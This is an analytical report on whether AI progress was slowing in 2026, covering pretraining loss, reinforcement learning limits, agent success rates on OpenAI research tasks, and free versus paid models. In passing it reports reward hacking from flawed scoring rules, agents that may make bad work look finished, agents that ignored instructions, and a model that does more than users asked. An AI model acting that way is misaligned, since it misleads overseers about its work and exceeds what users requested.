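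Both companies were therefore still improving their pretraining in 2026, but Anthropic's data show no change close to OpenAI's sevenfold one. OpenAI may have been catching up after a long period of concentrating on other methods, or its test text may make the bend look larger than it is.

A future plateau in loss would also be hard to interpret. The loss can't reach zero because even a perfect model couldn't predict some tokens, such as an arbitrary name a programmer chose, and nobody knows how low it can go. GPT-6.2 Astra has removed about half of GPT-4's avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, and about 70% if it is 0.70. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near the floor, even though each small gain would bring a larger increase in intelligence. If so, a flattening curve would not be enough to show that pretraining had stopped being useful, and analysts would also need scores on hard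 tasks.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss levels that they will not go below until they can monitor their models better. Such an agreement could make loss a less reliable measure of progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost and without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it ends the training run.

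### Why reinforcement learning might slow down

Pretraining was nearly flat when reinforcement learning took off, so one could have expected a slowdown in reinforcement learning to slow the whole field. The argument for such a slowdown is that developers can't keep scaling reinforcement learning so quickly. Early reasoning models probably used little computation for it compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply that amount many times without spending much more overall. But it eventually becomes a large part of the budget, and then it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

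Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of computation, reinforcement learning starts at 1 unit, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same amount of ability.

| Reinforcement learning, units | Total, units | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 101 to 110 | 9% |
| 10 to 100 | 110 to 200 | 82% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 200 to 1,100 | 450% |

A developer can afford the first two tenfold increases within a year or so. After that, if its training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, another tenfold increase takes about 22 months. If the earlier increases took six months each, the annual gain from reinforcement learning would fall to about a quarter of its previous level. Rising costs would be the ceiling in this case.

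The forecast in section 6 rests on this argument. Its author expected METR's doubling time to lengthen from about three and a half months back to the older seven, with the slowdown beginning in 2026 and complete in 2027. Models would keep the lead they had already gained over the old trend. Two years at the shorter doubling time would give them a horizon about 11 times as long as the old trend would have.

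So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in the overall results. The Information reported a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November update, and the ECI kept rising at roughly its earlier pace up to GPT-6 Astra. METR's investigation at Anthropic (section 6) also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

This counts against the part of the forecast about 2026, but less strongly than it seems. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly in February. If reinforcement learning had continued to add as much as before, the combined pace should have risen, but on the public ECI it barely did. Reinforcement learning may therefore have slowed while pretraining made up the difference. The argument's prediction would then hold for one method but not for the total. This is only a possibility, because the link between loss and test scores is unstable. It is also less plausible for Anthropic, whose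 AECI gains sped up much more than its improvements in loss.

The argument may also be wrong to treat the amount of computation as the main source of gains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far less. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed so much that total training computation is now a worse guide to a model's capability than its pretraining loss. If developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, reinforcement learning can continue to improve after its share of the budget stops growing. Neither company has published that share, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to the point where the slowdown should begin.

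Reinforcement learning may run out of suitable tasks before it runs out of computation, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails. Researchers disagree about how far the method can improve a model beyond what its pretrained version could already do occasionally. On the pessimistic view, the pretrained model sets the limit, and the pretraining gains of 2026 would raise that limit by enabling the pretrained model to occasionally solve harder problems.

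The tasks also need correct scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. Kaplan warns that intense training magnifies any mistake in those rules, because the model learns to maximize its score. Using more computation to train on a badly scored task can therefore make the model worse at what its developer wants.

A slowdown in 2027 could also be deliberate. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reported. A delay that long can flatten a short-term chart, so it makes sense to check for announced pauses before concluding that a training method has run out of gains.

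### Limits of data, computation and the approach itself

The older argument about data is that the internet has a limited amount of useful text. Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI company Spellbook, told AFP that scaling on language data alone was destined to hit a wall. Developers have since come to depend less on new human text. Reinforcement learning uses tasks and scores instead of written solutions, and models can generate some of the text used to train later models. The fall in pretraining loss in 2026 shows that a shortage of text had not stopped progress by then, at least in predicting code. The shortage may matter more in fields with few written records and no automatic way to check answers.

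Computation will become a financial limit if spending has to keep growing as it has. A developer that spends $10 billion a year and increases this 3.5-fold annually would need about $1.5 trillion a year four years later. Kaplan replies that individual training runs may not have to grow like this, and he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run. But he also calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His argument is therefore more convincing for single runs than for a company's total budget.

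Ord has argued that much recent progress depends on using ever more computation per task, which can't continue for long. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this, and section 3 described the supporting cost data.

Other critics think the approach itself is limited. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence by becoming larger. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in 1,000, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

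The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and agents can run their code to find out what failed. If a model repaired 99% of its errors in this example, it would complete the 10,000-token answer correctly about 90% of the time. Agents now finish long tasks, which suggests that they recover often enough to defeat the simple version of the argument. LeCun also argues that models learn too little about the physical world from text. That could be true even if models keep improving at mathematics and programming, since gains there hardly test the claim.

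In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in May 2026 that much of the latest advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the models, so it didn't prove that larger language models would keep improving. The ARC-AGI-3 results in section 3 show that such software can have a very large effect, but GPT-6 Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points with the same minimal harness. OpenAI's loss figures, published six months after Marcus wrote, also show that the models themselves were improving in 2026, because a model predicts the test text without any tools. The figures can't show how long larger investments will continue to produce such gains.

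## Whether test gains carry over to real research work

Nearly all the gains described so far come from tests with a known answer or an automatic check. Researchers' requests are often vague, depend on a company's private code, and sometimes turn out to be impossible. Models could keep improving on tests without becoming much more useful for such work. OpenAI has published the most detailed data on this, estimating how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them.

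### Success rates inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its agents' estimated success rates for March and October. The table adds the odds (successes per failure).

| Time a person would need | Success, March | Success, October | Odds, March | Odds, October | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.6-fold |

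Odds are fairer than percentages for comparing the two rows because, on the S-curve from section 2, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount wherever the model starts. A simpler comparison is that the agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than in March on tasks half as long (23%).

OpenAI described how it makes such estimates in a September report. An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' sessions with coding agents, and the company sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It counted only tasks with a clear outcome, and its chart left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

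Leaving out unclear outcomes can raise or lower the reported success rate. If agents succeed at 40 tasks, fail at 40 and leave 20 unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also mistake flawed work for a success. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If this error stayed constant, it would distort the trend in success rates less than the rates themselves, but newer models may be better at making bad work look finished.

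In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The announcement and the November figures are compatible, since a system can be capable of a few days' work and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone, but they give very different impressions of how much people can rely on the agents.

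Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI gave three of the rates below, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported the other two in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
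| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

The first two mostly involve reading and reporting, while the rest require changes that must work inside a large existing system. Agents are therefore still weak at building the environments that reinforcement learning depends on. For broader groups of tasks between August and October, TechRadar gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

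With success rates this far apart, the overall rate can rise just because researchers hand over a different mix of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this. The September report gives some reason for concern, since it found that from January to August agents' work had grown notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

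The mix of tasks would have to change greatly to explain the whole gain. If success rates stayed fixed at, say, 60% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones (invented figures), easy tasks would have to grow from 26% to 72% of the total for the overall rate to rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that large within one band of task length seems unlikely. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the monthly success rates for each kind of work.

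OpenAI's researchers value the newer models. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents build these models for a living. But they also have hard problems to use the models on, so their answers are evidence against the idea that users notice no difference.

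There is less sign that the agents' work has affected OpenAI's results. Between May and October, the agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for each calendar day. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. The two versions use different tests, so the gap may not reflect faster progress. An average over more than a year would also hide a recent speedup, and ideas that agents tested in October may not reach a released model until 2027.

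### Naam's case that real horizons are minutes long

Naam argues that tests greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks agents can handle reliably. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart much like OpenAI's, but covering only one period. From the two companies' data, Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its agents and redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of the company.

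To compare these figures with tests, Naam needs an 80% time horizon for the newest models. METR's chart goes up to Claude Mythos Preview, which had one of four hours in early 2026. He extends it with the rule of thumb from section 5, one doubling for every five points on the ECI:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(gain in index points / 5)

The horizons he gets this way are roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. He estimates a more than hundredfold overestimate in the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast progress published in 2025.

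The rule of thumb of five index points per doubling holds up fairly well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points and METR's 50% horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is 5.9 doublings, or about one for every four points. Using four or six points instead of five makes little difference, because Mythos Preview was already close to the newest models. If Mythos Preview's index score was about the same as Claude Fable 5's 162.5, GPT-6 Astra is 4.5 points ahead of it. Astra's 80% horizon would then be 8.7 hours at four points per doubling, 7.5 hours at five and 6.7 hours at six, or 25 to 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

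Naam's starting figure of four hours is less certain. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon (section 4), which would widen the gap further. None of these corrections comes close to removing the gap.

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, though people disagree about what the gap means.

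### Whether the gap is growing

As section 4 explained, a constant gap would only delay when test gains show up in real work. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 22 months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more to whether there is a ceiling. He says that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

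OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. METR's curve from section 4 has two unknowns, the 50% horizon *h* and the slope *β*, and two bands of task length are enough to calculate both. If the typical lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale), one band's tasks are twice as long as the other's, and the slope is

*β* = log₂(odds on shorter tasks / odds on longer tasks)

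This gives 1.0 for March and 0.66 for October. The horizons follow from the same curve.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages therefore support opposite conclusions about whether test gains carry over to real work. The horizon on real work grew only a little more slowly than METR's horizons at 50% success, but much more slowly at 80%. Between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-6 Astra in September, the index rose by about eight points, for which Naam's rule predicts 1.7 doublings. The 50% horizon doubled 1.4 times and the 80% horizon 0.4 times.

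Success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in section 4. This effect can even make a worse result look better. If the agents had succeeded at 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would be 50% longer, at 24 minutes. The 50% horizon would change by only six minutes.

Naam has better data for short tasks than this two-point fit, since OpenAI's September chart covered several task lengths. His finding that agents often fail at 15-minute tasks may well be right, and it matters to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised. But it doesn't show that progress on longer tasks is slow. The October agents did better on tasks twice as long, which is evidence against slow progress and doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

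An 80% horizon measured across all kinds of work may also stay short while agents improve greatly at some of them. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the success rates above would average 52%. Perfect monitoring would raise the average only to 62.5%. The average couldn't reach 80% until agents became much better at inference code, even on short tasks.

### Why real tasks look harder

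METR and OpenAI may be measuring human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a job that METR would count as 160 minutes may count as little as 16 for OpenAI. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, and the delay from 22 months to about seven.

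Differences between METR's testers affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. This remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

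Flawed requests shorten a model's apparent 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5 in section 4 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If 15% of the requests at every length were impossible, the model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its apparent 80% horizon would fall to about two and a half minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 157 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

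Test makers remove impossible tasks when they find them, so some of the gap between tests and real work comes from people asking for things that nobody could do. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for flawed requests, and he says his overall conclusions change little when he varies the adjustment. Still, a small error in the estimated share of flawed requests would change the adjusted figure considerably.

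People also ask for more as models improve. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Even tasks that take a person the same three hours can differ in difficulty, because one may be routine while another needs several difficult decisions. If researchers gave agents mostly routine work in March and more difficult work in October, the success rates would understate the improvement. The growth in monitoring would have the opposite effect, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger. Researchers could find out by giving an old and a new model the same tasks.

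### The same research task with two models

METR's earlier productivity experiments compared people working with and without AI. Its first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second trial began that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results became unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time properly for developers who ran several agents at once.

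Comparing two models avoids the refusals because every participant gets to use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November, describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months apart. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

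This is the most direct evidence that a gain between two recent models carried over to people's research work. Random assignment kept better researchers from choosing the stronger model, and the fixed task kept people with that model from choosing harder work. The result also doesn't depend on an estimate of how long the task should take.

The factor of 1.8 applies to human time, not to the script's speed. The pilot counted active human time, which favors a model that works alone for longer while its user does something else. It also used only one task, with a result that a program can measure, and Fable 5 may have happened to suit that task. METR labels such notes unpolished and says they go through less review than its research posts. Repeating the experiment on tasks with no obvious number to improve would show whether Fable 5's advantage extends to them.

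METR has also tested agents working without people on a fixed task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models a version from March 2026 that people had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and other costs.

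The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% speedup, so the full budget would pay for about a 4% speedup from human work. This estimate is very uncertain. Some of the evidence for it came from two of the project's most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

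METR's summary measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The Decoder reports that the project's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many weren't very original. The newer models had therefore begun to contribute where the older ones couldn't, but they were still poor value at large budgets.

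### Work that needs judgment

Both of METR's fixed tasks give an agent a number to improve. There is no such number for choosing a research question or deciding whether an experiment is worth running, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. In the November update that introduced the TH2 suite, Kinniment and colleagues also reported tests closer to this kind of work. Newsroom America summarised two of them, drawing on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

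In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. An evaluation has to measure the right ability, resist cheating and be neither too easy nor too hard, and a program can't check all of that. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models did improve at evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The staff could have found nothing useful despite this improvement if the bar is a competent design and useful means good enough for METR to adopt. Three or four verbal grades are too coarse to give a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

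In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on complete research projects. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then had agents try to answer them. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. Because neither paper had been published, the agents couldn't have found the results online or learned them in training. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

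The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Other AI tools that reviewed their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They finished hours early and used less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

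Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges another problem, that its writers are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed themselves too early. One reader pointed out that managing time and deciding when to stop depend on the harness as well as the model.

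This study measures performance at one date, so it is not evidence of a plateau. The team plans to repeat it regularly with newer models, which would show any trend. Some of the failures, such as unspent budgets and ignored instructions, look fixable with more training or a better harness. Poor judgment about which direction to pursue may take longer to fix, because developers have no quick way to score it.

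OpenAI's interviews with its researchers offer slight evidence that models have begun to contribute research ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some described developing ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections about two models, and colleagues may divide credit for the same conversation differently. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

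### Checking finished mathematics

Test gains have led to new research most clearly in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released proofs that fill 722 manuscripts. That number can't be compared with an earlier model's score without a count of failed attempts.

If a result has a proof in Lean, people need only check the formal statement, but without one, a specialist has to follow the whole argument. The First Proof project used 30 referees for 39 submissions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need more than 550 referees, though many of their proofs may be easier to check than First Proof's.

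A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the manuscript is right, as the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work (section 2) illustrates. When the two differ, mathematicians can trust the theorem if its Lean statement is correct, but they can't rely on the manuscript's explanation of why it is true.

Length is another obstacle. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten its Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check either version, but no mathematician could read the first, and even the second would take a team a long time to read. Until people understand the argument, they can't easily use its methods on other problems.

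## Why free tools and the strongest paid models leave different impressions

Most people who use AI have never tried the models at the top of these charts. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, argued on X that this had split opinion about AI between two groups who were "speaking past each other". The first group had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and still judged AI by it. The second paid for the newest coding agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.

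He blamed the gap partly on people using old and free models. They were sharing videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash, which he thought was weak evidence about the newest agents. But he didn't expect a subscription to close the gap, because recent gains were largest in technical work. Search, writing and advice had improved less because a program can't easily score them for reinforcement learning and they bring developers less money. Someone could therefore pay $200 a month, ask mostly for advice, and see little change.

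Karpathy was describing posts in his feed, and the people in the two camps had chosen their own tools. Someone who already finds AI useful is more likely to pay for it, so some of the difference in opinion may predate the difference in models. Still, we can check his claims about which models people use and where the gains are.

### Who uses which model

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and more than 1.2 billion use it every week, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about one paying user for every twelve weekly users.

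The number of people paying for ChatGPT rose from about 59 million in February to 100 million in December, or from 6.6% to 8.3% of weekly users. Both totals include consumer and business accounts. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* gave figures of more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users in July, which would suggest that the number of payers doubled in five months. However, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) explains that OpenAI had published the 50 million in February and that it left out nine million people with business accounts.

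Household spending gives an even lower figure, with about 3% of American households paying for an AI service in February, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). The figure comes from Bank of America Institute data on customer transactions and excludes people whose employer or university pays.

Many paying users don't use the strongest model either. The table shows what ChatGPT's personal plans offered in autumn 2026, shortly before GPT-6.2 was released. The information comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, except for the price of the Go plan, which comes from Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025).

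| Plan | Dollars a month | Everyday chat | Most powerful option in chat | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna with more thinking time | no |
| Go | 5 (in 2025) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna with more thinking time | no |
| Plus | 20 | GPT-6 Sol | Sol at high reasoning | only in Work and Codex |
| Pro | 100, 200 or 500 | GPT-6 Sol | Astra | in chat, Work and Codex |

Luna is the smallest model in its family, and Work is ChatGPT's mode for long assignments. Go subscribers paid but chatted with the same model as free users. Plus subscribers who stayed in the chat window never used Astra, although their subscription included it.

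Subscribers may also be using a different model from the one they think they are. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switched to GPT-5.6 at medium reasoning once a subscriber used up the weekly Astra allowance in chat. In August, OpenAI tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation, but only in chat (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Work and Codex kept the original, so two subscribers who disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol may have been using different models.

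Price has become a smaller barrier since Karpathy wrote. GPT-6 Astra reached the $20 plan, with limited use, within days of its release, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. GPT-6.2 Astra was available at the same price in November. In the reactions thezvi collected, one admirer of the model said it used up his $20 allowance so quickly that he still did most of his coding with Claude Opus 5.5. The $20 plan therefore lets people find out what a frontier model can do, but doesn't include enough use to work with it all day.

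Free users also have better options than the default. In Codex they could use GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored four points higher than Luna on Artificial Analysis' index. Financial Express reported in *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to masses with Sol, Luna* that they could get the newer GPT-6 Luna by installing the desktop app, while the website still gave them older models. Few people who just want a quick answer would look for either, and Axios reports that basic information search is the most common use of chatbots among American adults. For light users, habit and the kind of task may now explain more of the gap than price does.

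### How many months behind the free model is

When Karpathy wrote his post, free users had good reason to be unimpressed. Until December 2025, ChatGPT automatically sent some of their harder questions to a reasoning model. Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI then ended this, so free users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose the reasoning model each time. According to Michigan Public, in spring 2026 they could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a weaker version.

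In August 2026, OpenAI made Luna the free default and removed the limit on ordinary text chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for file uploads, images, voice and data analysis. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* objected that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. Free users did get a better model, but they could no longer see what the best one could do.

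Dividing a gap in index points by the index's yearly trend gives an estimate of how many months one model is behind another:

months behind = 12 × gap / points gained per year

At 14 points a year, the recent pace of Epoch's index, a gap of seven points is six months.

For Luna, the available scores come from Artificial Analysis instead. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (July 2026) lists scores of 51 for Luna, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5, which put Luna nine points behind the leader. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, which uses a later version of the index, lists 37 for Luna and 51 for Claude Opus 5, a gap of 14 points. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are less than a point apart on Epoch's index, so most of the increase in the gap probably came from the new version of the test.

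A point on this index therefore has no fixed size, and we can only guess how it compares with one of Epoch's. If a point in the July version was worth one Epoch point, Luna was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out. If it was worth half an Epoch point, Luna was about four months behind. The frontier had advanced for another four months by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, which puts the free default roughly eight to twelve months behind the best public model.

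That estimate may understate the gap free users experience, because the scores are for Luna at its maximum reasoning setting, while everyday free chats use the instant one. But a small model doesn't necessarily trail on every test. OpenAI reported in July that Luna had outscored Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at about a sixteenth of the cost, though OpenAI chose which results to publish.

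### Why ordinary requests hide the gap

Users may not notice even a year's gap between models if the older one already handled their requests well. Suppose the paid model is one unit more capable than the free one on the S-curve from section 2. On easy requests where the free model succeeds 98.2% of the time, the paid one succeeds 99.3%, so someone who makes ten such requests a day would see one fewer failure every nine days. On a problem that the free model solves half the time, the same advantage raises the success rate to 73%, which a user would notice within a week or two.

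OpenAI's figures on factual errors show a similar pattern. On financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail, answers with at least one error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the error rates themselves, but if GPT-5.5 Instant made an error in 20 answers out of 100, Luna would make one in about eight and Sol in about six. Moving from GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free model, to Luna, the new one, would prevent about twelve faulty answers, and paying for Sol would prevent only one or two more. Users who don't check the facts might miss both improvements.

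The votes behind the Arena leaderboard mix easy and hard requests in the same way. Leaving out ties, a model that leads by *D* rating points should win this share of votes:

share of votes = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The 25-point lead from section 1 gives 53.6%. That sounds like a trivial difference in ability, but it may not be. Suppose two models answer 90% of voters' requests equally well, so the votes on those are split evenly, and the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on the rest. Its overall share is

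0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%

and its lead is about 28 points. On the hard requests alone, the same votes would give it a lead of about 380 points. A small lead on Arena is therefore compatible with a very large one on the problems a researcher cares about.

This difference is also too small for one person to notice. If someone compares the two models ten times and the stronger one has a 54% chance of winning each vote, the weaker one wins more votes 28% of the time, and they tie 24% of the time. The person would need about 1,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A user who says that two leading models feel the same is accurately describing ordinary use.

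Scores on different kinds of work support Karpathy's claim that the gains are uneven. Digital Trends compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using OpenAI's test results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex command-line work, Astra scored 57.9% and Sol 37.3%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, they scored 72.6% and 65.7%. Converted to odds, as in section 8 for OpenAI's agents, Astra's score was 2.3 times Sol's on the first test and 1.4 times Sol's on the second. Two tests chosen by the developer don't prove a general rule, and neither measures conversation.

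Karpathy's other explanation, that companies neglect everyday use because it earns them less, looks weaker at the end of 2026. OpenAI tuned one version of Sol for everyday chat and now has a test, LifeVal, for challenging everyday tasks. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at about a seventh of the cost. If so, everyday abilities are still improving, and people can get much of the benefit from a cheaper model released two months after the old flagship.

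People who don't use frontier models, or who are unimpressed by ChatGPT's answers, don't necessarily think AI has stopped improving. Axios cites a Pew Research survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. The survey covers opinions about AI in society as well as personal experience with chatbots, so it can't show what free users think of their own tool.

### Heavy users who see stagnation or decline

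Karpathy's account can't explain why many people who use the strongest models every day disliked GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz found the reactions mostly negative and concluded that the model was highly intelligent but had poor judgment. He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what users wanted and tended to do more than they asked. Sam Altman admitted at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

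As section 1 noted, people with hard problems were happier. One user said Astra could prove things that Opus 5.5 couldn't, and another said it quickly got further than Claude Fable on very hard logic problems. Several had stopped prompting Astra directly and had another model give it narrow tasks instead. One of them recommended this for difficult science and engineering, as long as the other model kept Astra on task.

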